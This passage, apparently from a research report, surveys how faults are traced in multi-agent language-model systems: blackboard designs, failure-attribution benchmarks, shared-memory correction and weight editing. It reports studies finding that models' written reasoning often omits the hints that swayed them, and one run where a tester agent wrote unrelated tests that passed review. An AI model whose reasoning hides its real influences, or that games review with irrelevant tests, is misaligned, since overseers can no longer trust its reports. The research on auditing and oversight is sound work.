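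Under the proposal, an agent could reason about what it had done and how sure it had been, but it couldn't inspect its long-term memories, including the rules that made it act. Laird and colleagues chose this limit partly to keep processing efficient. They also note that an agent's reasoning about its own thinking can rely on partial or mistaken theories. Its explanations could therefore be sincere but wrong, so an auditor would still need the developers' tools to check them against the rules that ran.

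## Can faults be traced when language models share a blackboard?

Soar and ACT-R act through rules that a developer can print, even when learned numbers determine which rule is applied. Since 2025, researchers have revived the blackboard with language models as the knowledge sources, and sometimes as the scheduler too. The models write their entries in ordinary language, so anyone can read them, but it is much harder to find out what happened inside a model before it wrote an entry.

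### One round of LbMAS

In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, Han and Zhang (2025) present LbMAS as the first blackboard system made of language-model agents, each a language model with instructions for a particular role. The agents have no memories of their own and communicate only through the board. Most of the board is public, but agents that disagree can argue in a private section.

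For each question, a model first invents one to three experts suited to it. They join five standing agents: a planner, a critic, a cleaner, a conflict-resolver and a decider. A round then has four steps:

1. The control unit, which is also a language model, reads the question, the board and a short description of each agent, and returns a list of agents to run.
2. The first agent on the list receives the whole board in its prompt and writes a message.
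3. The program adds the message to the board, so the next agent on the list can read it.
4. When the list is finished, the control unit reads the new board and chooses again.

The process stops when the decider gives an answer, or after four rounds. If the decider hasn't answered by then, every agent proposes an answer and the program takes the one most similar to the rest.

The agents' instructions specify what each of them has to write, and so what an auditor can expect to find:

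| Component | What it has to write | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Control unit | The names of the chosen agents | Why it chose them |
| Planner | The problem and a plan | Why this plan and not another |
| Expert | Ideas and information | Which messages it relied on |
| Critic | The wrong message and an explanation | Messages it checked and accepted |
| Conflict-resolver | The agents and messages in conflict | Why they conflict |
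| Cleaner | The useless message and an explanation | What other agents had already done with the message |
| Decider | The final answer, or a note that it needs more information | Which messages settled the answer |

The control unit doesn't have to give a reason for leaving the critic out of a round, although the cleaner has to justify removing a message. If a mistake survives because the critic never ran, the control unit's list of names will show that the critic was absent but not why. Repeating the choice may not give the same list, because LbMAS runs its models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their output vary. Hearsay-II's scheduler was also hard to explain, but it calculated priorities from a fixed formula.

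Han and Zhang also tried the system without a control unit, letting each agent decide whether to respond. Accuracy changed by no more than about half a percentage point on three sets of questions, but the agents used roughly three to four and a half times as much text. An auditor would then face several smaller unexplained choices per round instead of one, since each agent would decide whether to speak without explaining why.

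A language model doesn't have to make this choice. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ARIADNE*, describe a blackboard system for programming contests that uses a formula to decide which draft program to work on next. Each draft's score is

average reward + C × √(ln(N + 1) / n)

where n is the number of visits to this draft, N is the number of visits to the draft it came from, and C sets how strongly the system favours drafts it has neglected. Suppose C is 1, N is 8, and there are two drafts. Draft A has an average reward of 0.7 after six visits, and draft B has 0.5 after two. A scores 1.31 and B scores 1.55, so the system leans towards B although B has done worse so far. It picks at random in proportion to the exponentials of the scores, which at a temperature of 1 gives B a 56 percent chance.

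An auditor with the visit counts and rewards can recalculate all of this, as with BB1's weights. The reward can also be partly inspected, because it weights correctness at 0.6 and speed and code quality at 0.2 each. But language models still write the drafts, so an auditor can use the formula to explain why the system returned to draft B, but not why draft B contained a bug.

### What the cleaner removes

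Suppose a team like LbMAS looks after the water pump. One expert writes that low pressure suggests a leak. Another writes that a technician replaced the gauge yesterday and it may be reading low. The cleaner removes the message about the gauge as redundant, and the decider recommends closing the valve. Someone who reads the board afterwards will think that nobody suggested the gauge might be wrong.

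Deleting a message causes a different problem if another agent has already used it. The planner might have read about the new gauge and written "test the gauge before calling the repair crew". LbMAS doesn't record which messages depend on which, so that plan would stay on the board, unflagged, after the cleaner had removed the message it was based on.

The cleaner has to quote the useless message exactly, so the text may remain in the cleaner's output. An auditor could recover it if the program saves that output, but Han and Zhang don't describe an archive of removed messages. To work out what information the decider had, the auditor would also need to know whether the cleaner removed the message before or after the decider read the board.

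Useless messages are worth removing from the board because every agent reads all of it. Each one adds to the text agents must process at every later step and may distract them. Han and Zhang tested a version in which the cleaner marked redundant messages but left them in place. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on general-knowledge questions, 0.5 on graduate-level science and 1.6 on mathematics. The science figure amounts to one question out of 198, so the losses may be partly chance.

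The test isn't evidence against keeping a full history, because the agents still had to read the marked messages. A program could show the agents a tidy board and save every message elsewhere, with the times it appeared and disappeared. This would use some storage but wouldn't lengthen any agent's prompt.

### What the benchmark scores measure

Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, science, dates and mathematics. It averaged 81.7 percent correct. ChatEval, in which several models debate, averaged 80.6 percent, and a single model, Qwen, averaged 80.1 percent when told to reason step by step. On the harder mathematics set, Qwen alone scored 76.4 percent and LbMAS 72.8. LbMAS randomly assigns each agent either Qwen or Llama, and Llama was weaker at mathematics. With Qwen in every role, LbMAS scored 78.6 percent.

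These scores all count correct final answers. They support the claim that a blackboard is a workable way to organise language models, but Han and Zhang did not test whether anyone could use the board to find out why an answer was wrong. They would have had many disagreements to examine, since all the agents agreed on about 90 percent of the general-knowledge questions but on only 29 percent of the mathematics problems.

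### Terrarium

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen have built a blackboard system meant for observation (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, *Terrarium*, 2025). They chose a blackboard partly because it puts communication in one place where people can inspect it. In one scenario, agents must schedule meetings, but each has private information about its own user's preferences, so none can solve the problem alone. The agents first discuss a plan on the boards and then act.

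Terrarium differs from LbMAS in ways that help an auditor. Its boards are append-only, so agents can add messages but not erase them, and the program logs the transcripts. It can also have several boards, each open only to agents whose decisions affect one another. An auditor can then rule out a board's messages as a direct influence on any agent that had no access to that board.

The environment also calculates a score for the whole group, such as how well a set of meeting times suits everyone. Researchers can introduce a fault, for example by making one agent work against the others or corrupting what agents read, and measure how far the score falls. Because they know what they changed, they can check an auditor's diagnosis against it. The score only measures the damage, though, and a large drop may be no easier to trace than a small one.

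### Naming the agent and the step

In the most direct tests of tracing, someone gets the log of a failed run and has to identify which agent caused the failure and at which step, a task researchers call *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 teams of language-model agents. An algorithm assembled most of the teams for particular questions. The other failures came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs four specialists, such as one that browses the web.

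The task in the benchmark is to find the *decisive step*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts labeled these steps by hand, spending 23 to 31 hours each. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels and settled those by discussion, so an answer that differs from the benchmark's label may still be reasonable.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to do the same job in three ways. The figures below are averages over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

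| What the model read | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| The whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| The log, halved repeatedly | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The two best scores, 53.5 percent for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2 percent for finding the step, belong to different methods. Reading the whole log helped the model compare agents, but it did worse than chance at finding the step. On the Magentic-One logs, some of which ran to 130 steps, the whole-log method still came within five steps of the right one 43 percent of the time, which would save an engineer a good deal of reading.

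Part of the difficulty was that the Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but not what it had been given to read, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They estimate that at least 21 percent of the failures in the dataset can't be reliably attributed from these logs. If an agent reports a wrong date, for instance, it may have misread a correct source or copied an error from its instructions, and its output looks the same either way.

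Chen and colleagues built a new benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with the inputs included. Their judge was a language model that could search the log for itself:

| What the judge had | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, inputs and a description of the system | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, plus the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

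Recording more therefore helped considerably, and rerunning steps helped a little more, but early mistakes remained hard to find. In Magentic-One, the judge identified the decisive step 52 percent of the time when it fell in the last third of a run, but only 8 percent of the time when it fell in the first third, perhaps because a bad plan does no visible harm until an agent tries to carry it out.

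TraceElephant also assigns blame differently from Who&When. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, TraceElephant attributes the failure to the checker, because the team could still have recovered until then. In LbMAS the critic is supposed to catch every error, so this definition would attribute to it many failures in which it took part. An engineer who wanted to stop agents from inventing facts would need to know the earlier step, where the fact was invented.

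### The best results of 2026

Accuracy on Who&When has risen a lot. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested models released since the original study. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports on a method trained specifically for failure attribution and tested on Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark whose builders made each run fail by inserting an error. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined that benchmark and another called AFTraj, which includes natural failures. These are some of the highest scores for naming the exact step:

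| Failures | Judge | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% |
| Who&When, long runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| AFTraj, natural failures | GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55% |
| Who&When Pro, inserted errors | *RecordRoute* | 89% |

GPT-4o's best result on the long runs in 2025 was 12 percent, which it reached when Zhang and colleagues had it pick the agent from the whole log and then check that agent's steps one by one. For naming the agent, Claude Opus 5 reached 67 percent on the short runs and 82 percent on the long ones. Judging from the percentages, Zheng and colleagues tested only about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so small differences between the models mean little. The improvement over 2025 is too large to dismiss because of the small samples, and newer models may do better still.

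The 89 percent figure calls for more caution, because the same method found the right step only 27 percent of the time on a benchmark with different agent systems and a different source of failures. Xu and Gao's study suggests why a high score on Who&When Pro may not carry over. The builders of Who&When Pro inserted an error by adding an instruction to one agent's prompt, then let the run continue. In one of the systems, a text game, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7 percent of the time, even without reading that reasoning.

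A simple word classifier found every error in the text game and 95 percent of those in a second system, smolagents, although it looked at one step at a time and could not compare that step with the rest of the run. Together the two systems supply more than half of the benchmark's text runs. Xu and Gao then trained language models on the text game's labels. These models scored almost 100 percent, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, without this training, started at 59 percent and lost 4 points.

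Xu and Gao didn't run this test on RecordRoute, so it may rely on such cues less than their trained models did. But results on natural failures matter more when choosing a tool to audit real ones. On AFTraj, which contains natural failures, the word classifier fell to 20 percent while GPT-4.1 stayed at 55 percent.

### A blackboard or direct messages?

None of these studies tests whether people or models find the responsible agent and step more often with a blackboard than with direct messaging. The closest is *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares the types of failure that occur when agents communicate through a shared pool of messages, a chain, a central coordinator or a network of equals. Runs with a shared pool had more cases in which agents departed from the specification, contradicted themselves or acted inconsistently with their own reasoning.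 Liu and colleagues suggest that later readers silently reinterpret what earlier agents meant.

In one of these runs, a team was writing a tool for transferring files. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, which passed the next review. Someone reading the shared pool can find the ignored request quickly because it is written in plain words, but they can't tell from the record whether the tester overlooked the request or misunderstood it.

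Most of the evidence on failure types is limited because all the natural shared-pool runs came from one program, MetaGPT, which may have failed in its own way for reasons unrelated to the shared pool. Liu and colleagues also made 408 controlled runs that varied only the communication layout and the pattern of repetition. From the logs of these runs, their tool recognised a chain 87 percent of the time and a central coordinator 89 percent, but a shared pool only 57 percent. This tested whether the tool could recognise the layout, not whether it could find a fault, but it suggests that a shared pool makes it harder to see which agent was relying on which.

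A shared blackboard could plausibly make faults either easier or harder to trace. If every agent reads the whole board and nobody deletes anything, the saved board contains most of what each agent saw at each step. In TraceElephant, accuracy fell sharply when these inputs were missing, and with direct messages a developer would have to record them separately for each agent. But when every agent reads everything, any earlier message could have influenced any later one. With direct messages, an auditor can rule out messages that an agent never received.

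Other recent work leaves the question open. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compares how well three layouts survive lost or faulty messages, but not how easily faults can be traced. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists the blackboard among its layouts and treats the choice of layout as a hypothesis to test. Liu and colleagues' controlled runs would be a good place to start, since many contain deliberate faults. Researchers could give the logs to the same judges and count how often they find the fault under each layout.

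### Does the text reflect the computation?

Even a complete board contains only what the agents wrote. When an expert in LbMAS writes "the gauge may be faulty, so test it first", the suspected fault may not be why the model chose the test. The model might have chosen the test because another agent had proposed it, and then added a reason.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions such influences. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed a model's answer to the one it pointed to, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25 percent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1.

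Both models are now old, and each answered questions alone, but the same experiment would work on a blackboard. A researcher could add a message to the board, find the agents that changed their answers because of it, and count how many cited it. LbMAS's experts don't have to name the messages they used. A developer could require them to, and the resulting citations would look like provenance, but the models would write them and might omit most of what mattered. A better check would be to remove a message and rerun the agent, as Debrief did with features of a pilot's situation. This would take many reruns because outputs vary at a temperature of 0.7.

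An agent's written reasoning can help a judge find a faulty step even if it doesn't reveal the underlying cause. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning from the text-game logs, GPT-4.1 and two other models became 42 to 46 points less accurate at finding the faulty step. In one run, the agent declared that a book was ready to be placed, although the log had already shown at an earlier step that the book wasn't there. A judge can catch such a contradiction from the text. The underlying cause was the instruction that the benchmark's builders had inserted, but a judge could score full marks for naming the step without discovering that instruction.

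Zheng and colleagues measured a different gap in 2026, between what a model's internal activity contains and what the model writes. They gave failed runs to seven small open models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and asked them for the decisive step. They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity at the end of each step and estimate whether that step was the decisive one. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the results were:

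| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three ways of asking the model | 14% | 7% |
| Probe of its internal activity | 48% | 29% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know more than their answers show. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probes were trained on labelled failures and the models received none when asked. Xu and Gao's word classifier showed that training on labels can pick up patterns that have little to do with understanding the failure. A probe can also find information in a model that the model never uses.

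A further experiment partly answers this. Zheng and colleagues found parts of each model that tended to attend to the decisive step, and used them to push the model's answer towards that step. Qwen 7B's accuracy on short runs rose from 14 to 30 percent. Choosing those parts required labelled examples, but the result shows that at least some of the information was already in the model and could be used in its answer. A critic on a blackboard might likewise write "no problem" while its internal activity points to a mistake.

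An auditor would find a translation of a model's internal activity into words easier to use than a probe's score. A developer with a tool that produced such translations could save one beside each message on the board and look for messages that don't match their translations.

The translation might itself be wrong, so someone would have to test it against known influences, much as the Anthropic team did with hints. Producing it would also require access to the model's internals. Han and Zhang used LbMAS's models through online services that returned only text, so they would have had to run the models themselves to save anything more.

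## Does editing a shared memory change what a language model does?

Suppose a team of language-model agents manages spare parts for the pumping station and returns faulty gauges to a supplier, Hartley Pumps. Hartley moves from Dock Street to Mill Lane, and a clerk corrects the address in the team's shared memory. The next gauge could still go to Dock Street, because the old address may also be stored elsewhere. The model may have learned it in training and stored it in its weights, or an agent may have copied it into its notes or its *context*, the text the model reads before it answers.

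Even an address that is only in the shared memory has to get through several steps before the correction changes what an agent does:

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The program recognises that both addresses are Hartley's and retires the old one | It keeps both as current |
| Retrieval | A search finds the new entry | It finds only the old one |
| Prompt | The agent receives the new entry alone, or both with dates | It receives both without dates |
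| Answer | The model uses the new address | It uses the old one, from the prompt or from training |
| Action | The agent puts the new address on the parcel | It reuses an old label |

### Two addresses in one prompt

Many agent memories use *similarity search*, which ranks entries by how closely their text matches the question. "Hartley Pumps is at 4 Dock Street" and "Hartley Pumps is at 12 Mill Lane" match a question about Hartley's address roughly equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested such searches on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. An outdated entry came first for 53 percent of the questions. Re-sorting the two best matches by date put a current entry first 92.5 percent of the time.

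Better retrieval did not reliably improve answers. With the re-sorted entries, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 56 to 33 percent for Qwen2.5 14B and rose only from 61 to 68 percent for GLM-4.6. Older versions of the fact were still in the prompt, below the current one. To isolate their effect, Murshed compared a store that kept the older versions with one that had overwritten them. Both stores returned the same entry first for every question.

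| Entries in the prompt | Qwen2.5 14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Current entry first, older versions below | 33% | 68% |
| The same, with the year of each entry | 98% | 96% |
| Current entry, older versions removed | 98% | 98% |

Without dates, the models had no reliable way to tell which entry was current. Showing the dates fixed most of the problem and takes almost no effort, but it works only if the dates are right.

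In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave their models the order of the statements by numbering them and telling the models that higher numbers replace lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the prompt contained the current statement and three unrelated ones. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact. Accuracy fell to 45 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and 88 percent for Qwen3 14B, and every wrong answer was the outdated one.

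Part of that drop may come from the test's corrections being invented, so that they conflicted with what the models had learned in training. One changed the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais, who wrote it, to Thomas Kyd. Models might be more likely to use a true correction about an obscure supplier.

An agent can also retrieve the right value and not use it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents tasks such as issuing a refund or updating a customer's address, where the correct value had changed since an earlier session. Similarity search retrieved the current value in 55 cases, but an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini used it in only 30. The true number of uses is probably somewhat higher, because the automatic check missed some values that the agent had reformatted.

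Agents did better with memories that replaced old values than with similarity search. These memories were either a table of facts or a summary that a model rewrote after each session. Agents using them completed 70 to 100 percent of the tasks with changed facts, depending on the model and the type of task, compared with 30 to 95 percent for agents using similarity search. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, completed every customer-support task with these memories and 75 percent with similarity search.

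### Retiring the old entry

The program can keep the old address out of the prompt only if it recognises that two entries describe the same fact. If the clerk writes "Hartley's is now on Mill Lane", a program that matches only the exact name "Hartley Pumps" may store the correction as a separate fact. When Murshed shortened names in this way, exact matching put a current entry first for only 17 percent of questions, down from 97 percent. Matching approximate names, in the questions as well as in new entries, still put a current entry first for 83 percent.

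Existing memory tools fail at different points. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated entries as invalid, but its standard search didn't use the marks. When Murshed changed the search to use them, Qwen's accuracy rose from 59 to 89 percent. ERASE, another method, uses a language model to keep, rewrite or delete each of the five stored entries closest to a new one. When GLM-4.6 did this, Qwen answered 98 percent of questions correctly from the resulting store. When Qwen2.5 14B did it, the method also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new entry didn't mention, so correcting Hartley's address this way could remove another supplier's.

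Graphiti keeps old entries and marks them invalid, which also preserves the history an auditor may need, but the agents' searches must leave those entries out.

### Conclusions that depended on the old address

The team's memory might also contain the note "use the harbour courier for returns", which made sense only while Hartley was on Dock Street. The clerk's correction doesn't mention couriers. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 cases in which a later remark made an earlier memory invalid without contradicting it outright. In half of them, the remark was about the same fact, as when someone who lived in one city mentions setting up utilities in a new one. In the rest, it was about something else that affected the old memory, as when someone who cycles to work mentions a broken leg.

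Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the language models they tested:

| What the model had to do | Same fact | Consequence of another fact |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a direct question about whether the old memory still held | 92% | 69% |
| Reject a request that assumed it still held | 30% | 14% |
| Handle an ordinary request that depended on the change | 71% | 55% |

Google has since released a newer generation of Gemini, which may score higher. But the gap between the first two rows suggests that asking a model about a correction may not show whether the model will act on it. If the clerk asks "Has Hartley moved?", the model will probably say yes, but it could still comply when a colleague writes "Book the usual courier to Dock Street."

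Chao and colleagues also built a memory that searches for affected entries whenever new information arrives and marks each one as current, outdated or unknown. This memory raised the overall score of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, from 9 to 68 percent. Most of the gain was in direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests, the model scored only 32 percent for the same fact and 43 percent for consequences, which is worse than Gemini without such a memory.

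If the courier note linked to the address it was based on, like the dependency records of a truth maintenance system, the program wouldn't have to guess. *PACMI* (2026) follows such links from an outdated memory to the memories that depend on it. The benchmark supplied the links in its tests, but a real team of agents would have to record them when it wrote the notes.

### When the memory and the training disagree

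A model's weights probably contain the location of a famous company's headquarters but not a small supplier's address. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how often five models adopt a false statement that contradicts their training. The questions asked about facts such as who directed a film, and the false answer was a single confident sentence. Some prompts contained only that sentence and the question. In others, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. A third set, using 100 of the 450 questions, told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

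| Model | Statement alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

Models therefore usually follow the supplied text if nothing else in the prompt conflicts with it. This helps anyone correcting a shared memory, but it also means a model will usually accept a wrong entry. The figures overstate how much knowledge the text displaced, because without the text the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly. Well-known facts were harder to override. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 95 percent of the most obscure subjects and 71 percent of the best-known.

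The instructions made the largest difference. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five did so essentially every time. An engineer could write a similar instruction for the shared memory, such as "take addresses only from the supplier list". But a general instruction to be sceptical of documents might lead an agent to reject true corrections.

Other experiments found a less stable balance between the text a model is given and what it learned in training. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London." Larger models tended to rely more on their training, but wording could matter more than size. Replacing a plain question with a sentence opening such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed how often Qwen3 14B gave its trained answer by as much as 95 percentage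 points. A coherent passage supporting the false claim made all 31 models more likely to accept it.

Coherence may also explain why earlier studies had different results. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2021 study in which models kept their trained answer about 47 percent of the time, and a 2024 study in which they adopted the supplied answer about 96 percent of the time. The 2021 study swapped a name in an existing passage, which left clues to the original, while the 2024 study used passages written to support the new answer. An entry that gives Hartley's new address, the date of the move and the reason for it may therefore work better than the address alone.

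Two further results suggest caution. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse on every kind of task requiring knowledge when the text contradicted their training, including tasks where they were supposed to rely on the text. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resist contradicting text more when it concerns facts that tend to change, and that a fact's tendency to change predicts this resistance better than its popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect for stable facts about films and books. Addresses change, so models may be more resistant to text that contradicts what they learned about them.

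### Changing the weights directly

Instead of supplying the right fact in every prompt, an engineer can try to change what the model has learned. ROME, an early method from 2022, treats one layer of the network as a table that produces an output for each input pattern. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how it installs a single fact with a rank-one update, which has the form

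W′ = W + uv<sup>T</sup>

The edit adds uv<sup>T</sup> to W, the layer's weight matrix. If k is the input pattern for "Hartley Pumps", the layer's output changes by u multiplied by the number v<sup>T</sup>k. The method chooses v so that this number is large for Hartley, and u so that the change leads to "Mill Lane". The layer's output for another input stays nearly the same only if that input's product with v is close to zero, which may not be true of inputs that resemble Hartley's.

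MEMIT (2023) spreads many edits across several layers. AlphaEdit (2025) restricts each update to directions that should not change the model's outputs for existing knowledge, including facts changed by earlier edits. Researchers usually tested such methods by checking whether the edited model gave the new answer, even when the question was rephrased, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

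Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that six editing methods corrected a model's mistakes on ordinary questions 38.5 percent of the time on average, compared with published success rates of around 96 percent. The usual tests supplied the correct preceding words of the answer before the model produced each new word, and cut the answer off at the correct length, so a model could pass even if it would otherwise have started wrongly or rambled afterwards. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate dropped to about 10 percent.

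A series of edits can also damage unrelated abilities. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that after 50 medical edits with ROME or MEMIT, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored almost zero on general knowledge and school mathematics. With AlphaEdit, the model scored 62 percent on mathematics after 100 edits of one type. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) puts AlphaEdit's limit at about 3,000 facts. That is a large improvement, but many companies would need more.

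Editing a model's weights also often fails to update implied facts. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises tests in which weight-editing methods made fewer than half of the related changes that an edit should have caused. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better in those tests. In a case from *Beyond Memorization*, an edited model reasoned its way back to its old medical answer because the edit had not changed the reasoning that led to it.

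Another approach trains the model on many artificial documents that all assume the new fact is true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a model trained this way can bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions, unless the developers take steps to prevent it.

Shared memory has a clear advantage for an auditor because anyone with access can read an entry, see what it replaced and restore the old version. Removing one of several weight edits is a research problem, which *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) argues for abandoning weight editing and supplying new facts through the prompt instead. Most of these experiments used small open models, so they don't show how well editing could work on the largest ones. But a business that uses a model through an online service usually can't edit the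 model's weights.

### Copies that the correction doesn't reach

Suppose the returns agent told a colleague on Monday that Hartley was on Dock Street, and the clerk made the correction on Tuesday. If the agent continues the same conversation, its own message is still in its context. Jeripity Venkata's second set of prompts is a rough test of this. When the conversation contained an earlier answer, GPT-5.5 was 14 points less likely to adopt the new statement and DeepSeek V3 was 43 points less likely, although DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases.

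A second memory can also bring back the old address. When Mishra and Mishra combined a table of current facts with a search of old sessions, agents did worse on changed facts than with the table alone, because the search returned values the table had replaced. The clerk would need to correct or hide the old address in both memories. Restarting the agent with a fresh context would remove Monday's message, but not a copy in another agent's notes.

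### Governed shared memory

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) treat shared memory as a data management problem, much like those database engineers face. They describe four ways a shared memory can fail and a remedy for each, and test the remedies in MemClaw, a commercial memory service.

| Failure | Example | Remedy | Result in MemClaw |
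|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage | A support agent reads notes meant for finance | Check each reader's permissions | An agent could read another team's notes until the developers fixed a fault |
| Stale propagation | One agent updates a shipping address while another still uses the old one | Control how updates reach other agents | All 8 new facts appeared in the first search after they were written |
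| Persistent contradictions | Two incompatible preferences both remain available | Let the newer entry replace the older | Correct in all 90 cases where the service accepted both entries |
| Lost provenance | Nobody can tell who wrote a fact or when | Store the writer, source and history of each entry | All 50 chains of four linked entries were complete |

The result for contradictions has a large exception, because MemClaw rejects near-duplicates before it checks for contradictions. This filter rejected 206 of the 400 test entries. Some were duplicates because the test program didn't vary its wording enough, but corrections often look like duplicates too. Hartley's two addresses differ only in the street, so MemClaw might reject the clerk's edit and keep the wrong address. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions first when an entry identifies its subject and the property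 it describes.

The leakage fault was in the route for fetching a note by its identification number. The service had the requesting agent's identity but checked only whether the agent belonged to the right customer account. After the developers fixed this, a repeat test found no leaks in 36 attempts. Searches were less strict, returning notes to agents outside the intended group in 72 of 164 attempts in the original leakage test. However, a separate test of how updates spread found no leaks between teams in 80 attempts.

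The other two successes are also limited. The eight new facts became available after a median delay of 0.83 seconds, but only to agents that searched for them. An agent with Dock Street already in its context might not search again. In the provenance test, the test program recorded which existing entry each new entry came from. The result shows that MemClaw preserves these links, but the test didn't check whether language-model agents would record them accurately.

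Margalit and colleagues built both MemClaw and the program that tested it. They published the faults and the test records, which makes the favourable results more credible. However, they did not compare MemClaw with any alternative, and they acknowledge that an independent replication would carry more weight.

### Who may correct the address

Anyone who can write to a store can also corrupt it. Write permissions reduce the risk by limiting who can change an entry, and provenance helps people find and undo bad changes. The pumping station could let only the purchasing clerk change supplier addresses, and require each change to cite the letter or phone call that prompted it. If a new address turned out to be false, the clerk could look for everything else that came from the same source.

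A memory's source may also affect whether a model acts on it. When Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 complete transcripts of earlier sessions, it completed only 75 percent of the customer-support tasks with changed facts, while the three models in their main experiment completed all of them. Opus quoted the new refund amounts correctly but sometimes declined to pay. It wrote that the record "traces back only to my own confirmation messages", which repeated what the customer had said, and asked for a supervisor's approval. This was one test of 50 short sessions. Still, the caution seems reasonable, since a fraudster could create the same record by asking for a larger refund in each conversation. If the record had included a supervisor's approval, the model would have had a better reason to pay.

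Strict permissions can also slow corrections. The returns agent may be the first to detect that Hartley has moved, when a parcel comes back from Dock Street. If it can't edit the address, it needs a way to propose a change and mark the current entry as doubtful until the clerk checks it. Otherwise the other agents will keep sending gauges to Dock Street.

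## Do people find more errors when they can read the reasoning?

People have to notice an error before they can correct it, whether it is a wrong supplier address, a bad rule or a faulty inference. Several experiments have tested whether being able to read a system's reasoning helps them do so.

In an early experiment, reported in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995), 20 practising financial auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that performed auditing tasks. The system gave three kinds of explanation: a trace of its steps, a justification for them, and an account of its strategy. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands provided only the trace.

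The explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Clancey's view that a trace leaves out much of what people want to know. But the experiment measured changes in belief and did not measure how many mistakes the auditors found. An explanation that makes people more willing to agree does harm when the advice is wrong. Ye and Johnson expected their results to apply in other fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify, which are also the fields where misplaced agreement would be hardest to detect.

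### A model that people could read

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested error detection directly in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some could see how the model worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same in every condition.

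In the first experiment, people who could see how the two-feature model worked were best at predicting its output. But they followed its ordinary predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed that model's, although following the two-feature model would have made them more accurate.

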